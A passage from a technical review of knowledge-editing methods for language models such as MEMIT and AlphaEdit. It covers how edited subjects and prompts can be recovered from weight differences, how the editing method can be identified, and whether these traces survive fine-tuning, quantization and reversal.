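If the entropy falls from 3 to 0.1 for one prompt and from 3 to 1.5 for another, the scores are 29 and 1. Dividing by the final entropy therefore strongly favours prompts for which the edited model puts almost all its probability on one answer.

The table shows how often the exact prompt was among the top 1, 5 or 20 candidates after 100 edits.

| Dataset | Model | MEMIT: top 1 / 5 / 20 | AlphaEdit: top 1 / 5 / 20 |
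|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 0.50 / 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.52 / 0.90 / 1.00 |
| CounterFact | Llama 3 | 0.51 / 0.81 / 0.94 | 0.45 / 0.77 / 0.87 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5 | 0.47 / 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.43 / 0.85 / 0.96 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 0.32 / 0.61 / 0.83 | 0.31 / 0.66 / 0.87 |
| zsRE | Llama 3 | 0.33 / 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.51 / 0.71 |
| zsRE | Qwen2.5 | 0.08 / 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.21 / 0.42 |

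AlphaEdit's prompts are somewhat harder to recover on Llama 3, and on Qwen2.5 with zsRE, while the two editors are about equal on GPT-J. The difference may be because AlphaEdit leaves the model less certain of the new answer, as it did compared with EMMET in the lifelong-editing study.

Exact match is a strict test because a different wording of the same question counts as a failure. For AlphaEdit, the top five prompts had an average semantic similarity to the true prompt of 0.85 to 0.89 on CounterFact and 0.77 to 0.83 on zsRE, where 1 means identical in meaning. An examiner who only needs to know the subject of the edit, such as somebody's employer, could often learn it from a prompt with the wrong wording.

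The base model matters much less for finding the prompt than for finding the subject. Sun and colleagues also ranked prompts by the edited model's entropy alone. For MEMIT edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact, this reduced the top-1 figure from 0.51 to 0.35 but the top-20 figure only from 0.94 to 0.92. An examiner who already suspects a subject could therefore make a good shortlist of prompts from the edited checkpoint alone.

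A longer list of prompts makes the search harder on zsRE. When the list grew from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts, top-20 recall for MEMIT on zsRE fell by 0.04 on Llama 3 and by 0.11 on Qwen2.5. On CounterFact, it fell by no more than 0.02. Sun and colleagues state the 0.02 limit for both datasets, which does not match their zsRE figures.

An examiner who has the subject and prompt can get the old answer from the base model and the new one from the edited model. After 100 MEMIT edits, the full procedure recovered the original answer in 32% to 35% of CounterFact cases using the best prompt, and in 74% to 81% using the best 20. On zsRE, the best 20 prompts yielded 42% to 65%. Some failures probably occur because the base model had never learned the fact. That would limit the exposure of private data, because only memorised data can be recovered from the base model. The paper doesn't report this answer-recovery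 step for AlphaEdit.

Some failures come from the edit itself. After an edit about where the metal band Anaal Nathrakh was formed, the true prompt ranked 17th, and most of the top five prompts concerned other locations, such as the band's headquarters. The edit had evidently made the model more certain about places in general whenever the band's name appeared. In other cases the edit raised the entropy instead of lowering it, which put the true prompt near the bottom of the list.

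### Several batches and a rough estimate of C

A publisher may edit a model many times before releasing it, in which case the examiner sees only the accumulated ΔW. This doesn't hide the subjects edited with AlphaEdit, because the same P applies to every batch and the rows of the accumulated ΔW are still combinations of projected keys. In the lowest edited layer, those keys also stay the same from batch to batch, because the layers below never change.

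Sun and colleagues tested two to ten successive batches of 100 facts. After ten CounterFact batches, AlphaEdit's recall was 0.99 on Llama 3, 0.97 on GPT-J and 0.96 on Qwen2.5, each within 0.01 of MEMIT's. On zsRE it was 1.00 for both editors on all three models. These results are less impressive if the list still had about 2,000 candidates, because 1,000 of them would be edited subjects and random guessing would give a recall of about 0.5.

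Recovery should become harder after several thousand edits. The edited matrices in Llama 3 have 4,096 rows, so ΔW has rank at most 4,096. After 10,000 edits to different subjects, the row space of ΔW would be too small to contain all the edited keys. If all the directions were random, an edited key would have about 64% of its length inside that space and an unedited key about 53%. The scores of edited and unedited keys would then overlap much more, though nobody seems to have tested KSTER at this scale.

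An examiner may also lack the editor's exact C. Sun and colleagues normally computed C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They then repeated the attack on Llama 3 using far smaller samples from Wikipedia, WikiText and the Pile. Recall reached its full level with about 100 samples for MEMIT and 10 for AlphaEdit, which makes AlphaEdit easier to attack in this respect.

The formulas suggest why. For AlphaEdit, the columns of V_N already lie in the null space, so V_NᵀPk equals V_Nᵀk, and leaving out P would change only the denominator of the score, from |Pk| to |k|. This would affect the ranking only if P removes a larger share of some keys than of others. An examiner might therefore do well without estimating P.

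For MEMIT, the examiner has to multiply ΔW by C, so errors in C change the recovered directions. If each sample is a passage that yields about 400 keys, as in the Wikipedia count cited earlier, 10 samples give about 4,000 keys, too few to span the 14,336 dimensions of Llama 3's key space. Multiplying by the resulting C would delete part of every edited key. A hundred samples give about 40,000 keys, which is probably enough to avoid most of this loss.

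### Why EMMET should be equally exposed

Sun and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and there appears to be no published test of KSTER on EMMET. The common form of the updates gives a clear prediction, however. EMMET's update is R M⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹, and multiplying it by C gives

ΔW C = R M⁻¹ Kᵀ

The rows are again combinations of the edited keys. If the keys and the residuals are linearly independent, the rows span the same space as MEMIT's, so every candidate gets the same score. Requiring an exact fit changes only the matrix between R and Kᵀ, which does not affect the score. The small constant that Gupta and colleagues add to M does not affect it either. For the same facts, subject recall should therefore equal MEMIT's, apart from rounding errors.

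Kwon and colleagues show more generally that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both reduce to a problem whose solution depends on statistics of the matrix's inputs but not its outputs. An examiner who can estimate those statistics can reverse their effect on the keys.

EMMET's prompts might be easier to recover than AlphaEdit's. If EMMET makes the model almost certain of the new answer, the entropy after the edit will be very low and the edited prompt will score highly.

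PRUNE should offer no protection either. It shrinks singular values but keeps the row space of ΔW, so KSTER's scores stay the same. RECT is harder to predict because it deletes entries. The rank of ΔW would no longer equal the number of edited facts, and multiplying by C could magnify the errors the deletions leave. In the two-dimensional example, an error of 0.05 in the first entry would change the direction (0.01, 1) to (0.06, 1). Multiplying by C then gives (6, 1), which is closer in direction to the unedited key (1, 0) than to the edited key (1, 1). With thousands of rows, some of these errors would average out. Nobody appears to have tested KSTER on RECT or PRUNE.

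Even FisherEdit, which can turn a single fact into a difference of high rank, does not necessarily hide its subjects. For a first batch, the equation that Yang and colleagues solve for each row of the update can be rearranged, and together the rows give

α (F ⊙ ΔW) = (R − ΔW K) Kᵀ

Multiplying each entry of ΔW by the matching entry of F therefore produces a matrix whose rows are combinations of the edited keys. The examiner would need a close estimate of F, which FisherEdit computes from 1,000 exam questions. It is unknown how close the estimate would have to be.

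### What the examiner needs to know

KSTER requires both sets of weights, knowledge of the editing method, and a list of candidates that contains the right subject and prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker could build such a list from public trends or a particular field. This is easy if the edits concern well-known people or companies, but much harder if the publisher removed information about a private individual whose name isn't on any obvious list.

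KSTER also returns N names whether or not the list contains the edited subjects. If the subjects are missing, the only warning is that even the best scores are low. The published tests always included the edited subjects in the list, so they do not show how low a score must be for an examiner to reject a name. They also do not show what happens if the examiner applies the formula for the wrong editor.

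An editor can deliberately disguise the edited subjects, at some cost to the model's general abilities.

Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Tokens Remember* that access to the base model is a strong and often unrealistic assumption, because the original is typically unavailable after an edit, particularly when the publisher made the edit to comply with a legal request to erase personal data. This objection is fair for a model that a company runs on its own servers and replaces with the edited version. It has less force for open models, because a publisher can remove an old version from its website but can't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

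## Can an examiner tell which editing method was used?

An examiner who has both the original and edited checkpoints should be able to tell AlphaEdit from MEMIT, and to recognise RECT after a single update. ROME, MEMIT and EMMET are much harder to tell apart, because all three can produce the same weight difference, ΔW, in a single matrix. These conclusions come from the update formulas, and nobody appears to have published a classifier that identifies the editor from ΔW. Sun and colleagues recover the edited subjects from ΔW, but they assume that the attacker already knows which editor the publisher used.

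### What each method should leave in the weights

The table applies to one update with N facts about different subjects, before any rounding. The rank can't exceed the number of rows in the matrix.

| Editor | Matrices usually changed | Rank of each ΔW | Entries changed | Input directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | 1 (one fact) | nearly all | C⁻¹k |
| MEMIT | 5 or 6, in neighbouring layers | N | nearly all | combinations of C⁻¹k₁ to C⁻¹k_N |
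| EMMET | 1, or the same 5 or 6 as MEMIT | N | nearly all | same as MEMIT |
| AlphaEdit | 5 or 6, in neighbouring layers | N | nearly all | combinations of Pk₁ to Pk_N |
| RECT | same as the editor it trims | close to the maximum | about 40% | those of the trimmed editor, plus noise |
| PRUNE | same as the editor it compresses | same as that editor | nearly all | same as that editor |

The number of changed matrices is the weakest clue to which editing method was used, because people choose the layers only by convention. Gupta and colleagues ran both MEMIT and EMMET on only layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, and then on layers 13 to 17.

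RECT stands out after one update because it leaves about 60% of the entries untouched, but that share shrinks quickly with further updates. If each update picked its 40% independently, the untouched share would be 8% after five updates and below 1% after ten. In practice it should fall more slowly, because RECT tends to pick entries with small base weights and would often pick the same ones again.

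An examiner can also check whether RECT trimmed a single ROME update by testing the entries that remain. All rows of a ROME update are multiples of each other, so any four entries at the corners of a rectangle in the matrix satisfy ad = bc, where a and d are diagonally opposite. If a random 40% of the entries remained, about 2.6% of all rectangles would keep their four corners, which is more than enough to test the rule. Ordinary sparse changes would not satisfy it.

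An examiner can recognise PRUNE only if it compressed some singular values, which then cluster just above the largest singular value of the base matrix.

Editors outside this family can leave quite different traces. KN, an older method that Gu and colleagues tested, finds individual neurons linked to a fact and adds scaled embedding vectors to them. Each neuron feeds one column of the output matrix, so ΔW should be zero except in a few columns.

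### A test for hard projection

AlphaEdit removes certain input directions completely, whereas the C⁻¹ in ROME's formula only reduces them. This difference gives the examiner something to measure. Rearranging the equation that AlphaEdit solves gives

ΔW = [RKᵀ − ΔW(KₚKₚᵀ + KKᵀ)] P

The right-hand side ends in P, and projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so ΔW = ΔWP. This is true of every batch. Because AlphaEdit uses the same P throughout, it is also true of the accumulated difference. The share of ΔW that lies outside the null space,

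q = ‖ΔW(I − P)‖ / ‖ΔW‖

should therefore be zero up to rounding error. The constraint that protects other knowledge thus leaves a mark of its own. The test is a derivation from the formula, and no published version of it seems to exist.

Two of the earlier worked examples show how other updates score. In both, C has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, and P removes the first direction.

| Key | Direction of ROME's rows | q, ROME | q, AlphaEdit | q, smallest exact update |
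|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 100) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (10, 1) | (10, 100) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.995 |

ROME has no projection, yet applying one to its first update would leave more than 99.99% of the norm. MEMIT's q for a single fact is the same because its update points in the same direction. More generally, C⁻¹ shrinks every direction that P removes at least as much as any direction that P keeps, so ROME's q cannot exceed the key's q. Plain editors also avoid heavily used directions, and the difference between them and AlphaEdit can be small.

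In a real model, even a random update can have a small q. If P removes 36 of the 14,336 input directions in Llama 3, a matrix whose rows point in random directions has a q of about √(36/14,336), or 0.05, so a threshold of 0.05 would not rule out a random update. The examiner needs a q close to numerical zero, and should compare it with the q values of practice edits made to the base model with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

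### What weakens the test

The examiner has to estimate P, which depends on both the editor's text sample and the cutoff, and small errors in the estimate matter. In the first example, ROME's rows lie only 0.6° from the null space. If the examiner's estimate of the removed direction were off by 1°, an AlphaEdit update would get a q of 0.017, which is higher than ROME's true value.

About 10 text samples may not be enough here, although Sun and colleagues needed only that many to recover AlphaEdit's subjects. The value of q depends entirely on P, while their ranking of candidate names hardly does.

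An unknown cutoff is easier to deal with. Suppose the editor removed 40 directions. If the examiner's P removes only the 30 most heavily used of them, AlphaEdit's q is still zero. If it removes 50, q also counts ten directions that the editor was free to use. The examiner can start by removing the most heavily used direction, then add the others one at a time and recompute q after each. For AlphaEdit, q should stay at zero up to the editor's cutoff and then start to rise, whereas for ROME and MEMIT it should rise gradually from the beginning. Errors in C distort this pattern most near the cutoff, where many eigenvalues are probably close together.

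Even a clear pass would not show that AlphaEdit was used, because Fang and colleagues added the same projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT. Projected MEMIT would pass. PRUNE would pass if it compressed a projected update, because the compression keeps the row space. RECT would pass only if the projection came after the trimming. Adam-NSCL, the continual-learning method from which AlphaEdit takes its projection, is not a knowledge editor but would also leave a small q.

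Comparing directions inside the null space may work better. Once the examiner has recovered some edited subjects, the examiner can use their keys to check which formula explains the rows of ΔW. In the earlier example with three directions, C has 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 on its diagonal and the key is (1, 1, 0.1). ROME's rows lie along (1, 100, 1000), and AlphaEdit's along (0, 1, 0.1). The cosine similarity between the two is only 0.20, even though ROME's q is just 0.001. They differ because ROME gives much more weight to the least-used direction, while AlphaEdit weights all the directions it keeps equally.

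This comparison uses more than 14,000 directions in Llama 3 instead of a few dozen. The examiner could score the candidate names once with MEMIT's formula and once with AlphaEdit's, and see which gives scores closer to 1. No published test shows how much the wrong formula would lower the scores.

### Can anything separate EMMET from MEMIT?

From a single edited matrix, nothing can separate them unless the examiner knows the residuals. Suppose EMMET computes an update from the residuals R. MEMIT would produce exactly the same ΔW from the residuals R(I + M⁻¹), because

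R(I + M⁻¹)(I + M)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹ = RM⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

For a single fact with s = kᵀC⁻¹k = 4, a MEMIT edit looks identical to an EMMET edit if its residual is 1.25 times as long. Sun and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove that nobody can distinguish a deliberately disguised update from an ordinary one without knowing R. A series of ROME edits to one matrix also adds up to some matrix times KᵀC⁻¹, so an examiner can't distinguish it from MEMIT or EMMET edits either.

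The positions of the important weights probably don't help an examiner identify the method either. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on the same subset of weights. When they applied their mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

MEMIT delivers less of the residual for facts whose keys have a small s, while exact EMMET delivers all of it for every fact. An examiner who has recovered the subjects, prompts and new answers could try to reconstruct the residuals by repeating the editor's search for the wanted values. But the result depends on the random prefixes added to the prompts, the number of steps and other settings, and an error of a few per cent in a residual's length could hide MEMIT's shortfall. A large batch would offer a better chance, because the relationship between s and the shortfall might be detectable across hundreds of facts despite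 these errors.

When the editor has changed several layers, the examiner may not need the residuals at all. Every layer's update aims at the same target z, the hidden state wanted at the topmost edited layer L. If each update fits exactly, then for every edited layer l

z = h_l + (L − l + 1) ΔW_l k_l

Here h_l is the hidden state at layer L just before the editor changed layer l. The examiner can compute it by putting the edited matrices from the layers below l into the base model. The equation gives one estimate of z per layer, and all the estimates should agree if the editor used exact EMMET.

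A small example shows why MEMIT's estimates of z would differ between layers. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0 and should reach z = 10, and the editor changes two layers. EMMET adds 5 in each layer, so the estimates of z are 0 + 2 × 5 = 10 and 5 + 5 = 10. If MEMIT achieves 80% of the intended change in each layer, it adds 4 instead of 5 in the first. That leaves a gap of 6, so it adds 4.8 in the second. The estimates are then 0 + 2 × 4 = 8 and 4 + 4.8 = 8.8.

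This check, too, has only been derived mathematically. It needs accurate keys, and those from a generic sentence may be too rough. It would also measure how completely the update fits, not which program produced it. With its usual stabilising constant, EMMET is the same as MEMIT with a tenth of the weight on preservation, so naming the method would still be a guess based on typical settings.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and merging

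Ordinary fine-tuning is the easiest alternative to rule out because it changes weights throughout the model. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares fine-tuned versions of a multilingual decision model with the released weights. In half precision, only 2% of the weights in the output head and 6% to 7% in the three layers examined were bit-identical, compared with 81% in the embeddings, which represent the input tokens. The total change was still small, with a norm of 6.34 against 1,427 for the whole model.

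An editor that changes five output matrices in Llama 3 alters at most about 4% of the model's weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The number of changed matrices is therefore a much better clue to the method than the size of the change.

This clue fails if someone fine-tunes only one matrix and freezes the rest, but the rows of ΔW may then help. A plain gradient step changes W by a sum of terms, each a column times a key from the training text, with neither C⁻¹ nor P to suppress the heavily used directions. For one key, the step points the same way as the smallest exact update, whose q was 0.71 and 0.995 in the worked examples. So q may distinguish plain training from these editors better than it distinguishes the editors from one another. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales every entry separately, which obscures the directions but also tends to raise the rank far above that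 of a small edit.

LoRA is a closer match. It trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight difference, ΔW = BA (*Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space*, 2025). The rank of ΔW cannot exceed the number of rows in A. If A has 16 rows, the singular values of ΔW drop to zero after the sixteenth, as they would after a MEMIT batch of 16 facts. People often apply LoRA to attention matrices too, which these editors don't change, but it can be confined to the same five output matrices.

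Two checks could still separate a LoRA update from an edit. The first is whether the keys of the edited subjects fit the update's row space. For an edit they should fit almost perfectly, but nothing in LoRA training makes the row space match a particular list of names. LoRA usually starts with random numbers in A, so after brief training many of its input directions may still be close to random. The second check uses the equation for z to compare estimates from different layers. These should disagree widely for a LoRA update, because its layers don't each take a fixed fraction of a common target. No one seems to have tried either check on LoRA.

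Model merging combines the weight differences of several models that share a base. In the basic form, the merged matrix is W₀ + α(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + …), where W₀ is the base matrix, each ΔW is one model's difference from it, and α is a scaling factor. Merging two rank-16 LoRA updates normally gives a difference of rank 32. Merging an edited model with a fully fine-tuned one hides the edit inside a difference that covers the whole network.

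Merging can also produce a sparse update that looks like RECT's. *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) fine-tunes a model on new facts, then scales down the weight difference and keeps only its top entries. But RECT ranks entries by their change relative to the base weight, so its surviving entries should show a sharp lower cutoff in |ΔW / W|. If the merging method ranks them by absolute change, as its formula suggests, the cutoff should appear in |ΔW| instead. The merged update would also fail the rectangle rule, because fine-tuning doesn't normally produce a rank-one difference.

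### What published classifiers can identify

Existing classifiers mostly trace a model's ancestry. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) computes a score from the weights of two checkpoints to decide whether they share an ancestor. On small test networks and GPT-2 models, the score perfectly separated descendants (fine-tuned, LoRA-merged, pruned or quantized, meaning stored at lower precision) from independent models and from models trained to imitate another's outputs. It also correctly classified ten public Llama 2 checkpoints, three as related and seven as unrelated. However, it puts all kinds of descendants in the same class, so it would identify an edited checkpoint only as related to its base.

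*Witness Overlap* (2026) determines which of two related checkpoints came first by comparing them with other models from the same family. With one comparison model, it placed merged models after their common ancestor in about 96% to 97% of cases. It doesn't identify the models that went into the merge.

*modelDNA* (2026) comes closer to identifying what someone did to a model. It samples each model's weights and finds the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces the merged model. The paper checks the recovered proportions against merges whose recipes are public. It also reports that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, so an examiner may first need such a tool to find the base model.

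Published comparisons of knowledge editors are mostly descriptive. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) uses heatmaps to show where different editors change the weights and compares how sparse the changes are. Youssef and colleagues look for signs that separate edited from unedited weights but don't try to identify which editor was used. None of this work provides an error rate for telling AlphaEdit from MEMIT, or either from LoRA.

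An examiner could estimate those rates by making a few hundred practice updates to the base model with each method and counting how often the tests above misidentify the method. The false positive rate is especially important, because an examiner could wrongly report that a publisher secretly edited a model when the publisher only fine-tuned it with LoRA. *modelDNA* is designed on the same principle, that a false accusation is worse than a missed match.

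## Does the trace survive fine-tuning, rounding or attempts to remove the edit?

After editing a checkpoint, people often fine-tune it, store it in fewer bits, or try to remove an edit. Any of these steps can change either the edited answer or the weight difference, ΔW, without changing the other. In one experiment on Llama 2, fine-tuning cut AlphaEdit's efficacy from 96% to 72% without changing any of the edited layers. An examiner with the base model would still find the edit's exact ΔW in those layers.

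### Do edited answers survive fine-tuning?

That experiment comes from Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, is the broadest study of the question so far and covers 254 combinations of model, editor, dataset and training method. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then trained the edited models on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the length and direction of the weights separately. The table shows efficacy (%) for 1,000 zsRE edits.

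| Model | Editor | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

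Cheng and colleagues conclude that MEMIT's edits last longer than AlphaEdit's. The clearest support is a run with 100 CounterFact edits to Llama 2, where both editors started at 100%. LoRA fine-tuning then reduced MEMIT to 94% and AlphaEdit to 66%.

On GPT-2 XL, whether MEMIT's or AlphaEdit's edits survive better depends on the fine-tuning method. After 10,000 zsRE edits, LoRA reduced MEMIT's efficacy by 68% and AlphaEdit's by 59%. Full fine-tuning hardly affected MEMIT but reduced AlphaEdit's CounterFact efficacy to between 19% and 22%, about the score of an unedited GPT-2 XL. The figure is exactly 21.92% for both 1,000 and 10,000 edits, so these runs may contain an error.

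The study also reports the share of successful edits that turned into failures. For 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA, this was 25.3% with AlphaEdit and 15.6% with MEMIT. But efficacy fell by 40 points with AlphaEdit and 30 with MEMIT in the same runs, which is impossible if both measures use the same test of success. Both measures do show a larger loss with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because ordinary text doesn't use the null space, so fine-tuning can overwrite it without penalty. But plain gradient descent seems unlikely to overwrite directions that the training text doesn't use. Each training step changes W by a sum of terms g kᵀ, where k is a key from the training text and g is a column of error signals. If the training keys have no component along some direction, the step doesn't change how W responds to it. LoRA's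 matrix A, however, starts with random numbers and so responds to every direction, including those the training text never uses. That might explain AlphaEdit's losses under LoRA on Llama 2, but not its collapse under full fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL.

A simpler possible explanation is that fine-tuning also changes the layers below the edit, so the subject's key may no longer match the one the editor used. Another is that AlphaEdit left Llama 3 with lower confidence in its new answers than EMMET did, which makes those answers easier to overturn.

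The study reports that training only the edited layers, or only the other layers, removes more AlphaEdit edits from Llama 2 than training all of them, but this claim may rest on a copying error. For 100 edits, it reports efficacy of 66% and 72% after the two selective methods and 98% after training all layers. That 98%, and the corresponding 90.55% for 1,000 edits, also appear in the study's main table as the results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. The same table lists 61% and 56.9% for Llama 2 with DoRA. If those are the correct figures, training all layers removed slightly more edits than either selective method.

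Edited facts are also more fragile than facts a model learned in training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models kept around 80% of the knowledge they had learned in training after they were fine-tuned. On most tasks, edits made with ROME and MEMIT had the lowest retention among the editors compared.

An examiner who can only query a fine-tuned checkpoint may therefore miss an edit. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily restore the old answer, either. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Common answers such as "English" or "piano" tended to persist, while rare ones such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tended to disappear.

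### What fine-tuning does to the weight difference

An examiner with the base model and the final checkpoint can compute only the sum E + F, where E is the edit's change to a weight matrix and F is the change from fine-tuning. How much of E is still readable depends on the kind of fine-tuning. The analysis below relies on arithmetic because there seem to be no published tests of recovering an edit's subject from a fine-tuned checkpoint.

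If fine-tuning froze the edited matrices, or applied LoRA only to attention, F is zero in the edited matrices and the examiner has the same ΔW as before. The method of Sun and colleagues, which ranks candidate subjects by how well their keys fit ΔW, would then give the same scores. It takes the keys from the base model, so changes elsewhere in the checkpoint don't affect them.

If someone merged a rank-16 LoRA update into a matrix that already held 100 edited facts, the total change to the matrix would normally have rank 116. When the ranks add up in this way, the row space of the total change contains the row spaces of both updates, so every edited key (after multiplication by C⁻¹ for MEMIT, or by P for AlphaEdit) still lies inside it. The extra 16 directions make wrong names match only slightly better. In Llama 3, a random vector would keep about 9% of its length inside the larger space,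 compared with 8% before. The examiner would overcount the facts by 16 but could still find the subjects.

Full fine-tuning usually makes F full rank, and E then has to stand out by size. A random matrix with the dimensions of GPT-2 XL's output matrix spreads its norm over 1,600 components, so its largest singular value is only about 1/27 of its Frobenius norm. A ROME edit has its whole norm in one component, which would still be the largest even if F were random and had 20 times the edit's norm.

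Real training tends to concentrate its changes in a few directions, and a large F of that kind could hide the edit. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the hidden states of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 further than editing did at every layer, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. This suggests that F can have large effects, but that it adds to E more than it cancels it. An examiner would do best to test the keys of suspected subjects against the leading components of the sum of E and F, rather than rely on its rank.

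### Rounding to 16 bits

Most open models come as 16-bit files, often in bfloat16, which stores each weight to two to three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight and is about 0.00098 for weights between 0.125 and 0.25.

Suppose four weights in that range already lie on the grid, and a rank-one edit changes the first row by (0.0024, 0.0048) and the second by (0.0008, 0.0016). The first row of the change is exactly three times the second. After rounding to the nearest grid value, the changes are (2, 5) and (1, 2) steps. These rows are no longer multiples of each other, so the change now has rank two. Measured in steps, its singular values are about 5.83 and 0.17. The edit's own component is nearly unchanged from its original singular value of 5.79, and rounding has added the smaller component.

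In a full-size matrix, too, a rounded ROME edit has full rank but still has one conspicuous singular value. Rounding errors behave much like random noise with a standard deviation of the step size divided by √12, here 0.00028. In a 1,600 × 6,400 matrix, the largest singular value of such noise is about 0.034. Holmov and colleagues measured an average norm of 18.47 for the ΔW of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, which is more than 500 times as large.

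Rounding hides more of the update when many facts are edited in one batch. In a Llama 3 matrix with weights around 0.02, the noise floor from rounding would be about 0.0065, and any component of a MEMIT or AlphaEdit update with a singular value below that would be lost in the noise. The examiner can count only the singular values above the floor, so the count may be lower than the number of edited facts.

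Rounding also interferes with two of the tests for identifying the editor. The first is the search for RECT, which leaves most entries of the base matrix unchanged. Rounding also leaves an entry unchanged if the edit would have moved it by less than half a rounding step. This step grows with the weight, so rounding, like RECT, removes changes that are small relative to the weight. But the cutoff for bfloat16 rounding is between 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight, while RECT's cutoff for a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL should be around 3%, judging by the relative changes that Gu and colleagues measured. A sharp cutoff near 3% therefore cannot come from bfloat16 rounding.

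The second is the test for AlphaEdit's projection, which checks that almost none of ΔW lies in the directions that P removes. Rounding noise spreads over all directions, so for a Llama 3 update with norm 1, it would put about 1.4% of that norm into the removed directions. That is more than the ROME update had there in one of the earlier worked examples. Keeping only the components above the noise floor before running the test should remove most of the problem.

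In any of these comparisons, if the base model is in 32 bits and the edited checkpoint is in 16, subtracting them directly makes every matrix appear changed. Rounding the base model in the same way first should make the unedited matrices match exactly.

Storing the edit separately, as a pair of thin LoRA matrices, avoids the rise in rank, because the product of the two matrices cannot have a higher rank than either of them, however coarsely they are rounded. An examiner who receives the edit in this form would see the low rank directly. *LadderEdit* (2026) reports that after 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, rounding such matrices to 8 bits lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.93 for the exact edits, and from 0.91 to 0.90 when the paper's own method had first reduced their rank.

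### Four bits and fewer

Researchers have measured how stronger compression affects the edited answers, but not how it affects the singular values of ΔW. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) edited Llama 3 with MEMIT in batches of 50 zsRE facts and compressed it to 8, 4, 3 or 2 bits with two standard methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Edit success fell most steeply between 4 and 2 bits, and it fell faster with GPTQ than with AWQ. Editing before compression worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ. Pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, weakened the edits steadily as the share grew. The study did not test AlphaEdit.

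An edited answer can thus survive the compression that people commonly use to run models on small machines, and the trace in the weights may survive too. Four bits allow 16 values, so if a group of weights runs from −0.06 to 0.06, the step between values is 0.008. Holmov and colleagues found an average norm of 3.91 for ROME edits to the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, or about 0.0008 per entry, a tenth of a step. Hardly any single entry is informative at that resolution. Across the edited matrix's 25 million entries, though, simple rounding would add noise with a largest singular value of about 0.34, less than a tenth of the edit's.

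This estimate assumes random errors. After rounding some weights, GPTQ adjusts the rest to keep the layer's outputs on sample text close to the original, which pushes its errors towards directions that ordinary text uses little. ROME and MEMIT put their edits in the same kind of directions, so the trace may be harder to see after GPTQ than after simple rounding. It would be easy to compare GPTQ and simple rounding on practice edits.

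### Reversing chosen facts

Removing the largest singular components of an edited matrix reverses many edits at once. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* presents a method meant to reverse only selected edits, for example to remove a false claim while keeping useful corrections. The method needs only the edited checkpoint and a list of the facts to reverse.

The method splits the edited matrix into its top components (256 for GPT-2 XL, 512 for larger models) and a remainder, which it leaves unchanged. It gives each entry of the top singular vectors a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that can shrink the entry. Training adjusts the gates until the model's predictions for the chosen facts match those of a copy without the top components. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the one at the end of the subject's name.

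The paper covers ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SimIE, a method that corrects successive ROME edits so that together they resemble one batch. The tests insert 100 facts and then reverse 50 of them. In the table, the first percentage is how often the next token for a reversed fact matches the original model's, and the second is how often the next token for a remaining fact matches the edited model's. Both are measured on CounterFact.

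| Model | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96 / 74 | 82 / 84 | 84 / 84 |
| GPT-J | 81 / 89 | 40 / 58 | 40 / 61 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 86 / 75 | 59 / 55 | 59 / 54 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 76 / 84 | 59 / 55 | 50 / 57 |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT edits are again about equally hard to reverse, and ROME edits are easier to reverse on every model. AlphaEdit's 40% on GPT-J represents almost no reversal, since the edited model already agreed with the original on 36% of these prompts. Reversing one AlphaEdit fact in GPT-J also changed the next token for 44% of the other edited facts.

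These prompts are rewordings of the ones the editor used. The paper tested only ROME on the editor's own prompts, and there the model's answers after reversal matched the original model's in 59% of CounterFact cases on GPT-2 XL and 46% on Llama 3. A model that looks repaired under one wording may therefore still give the edited answer under another.

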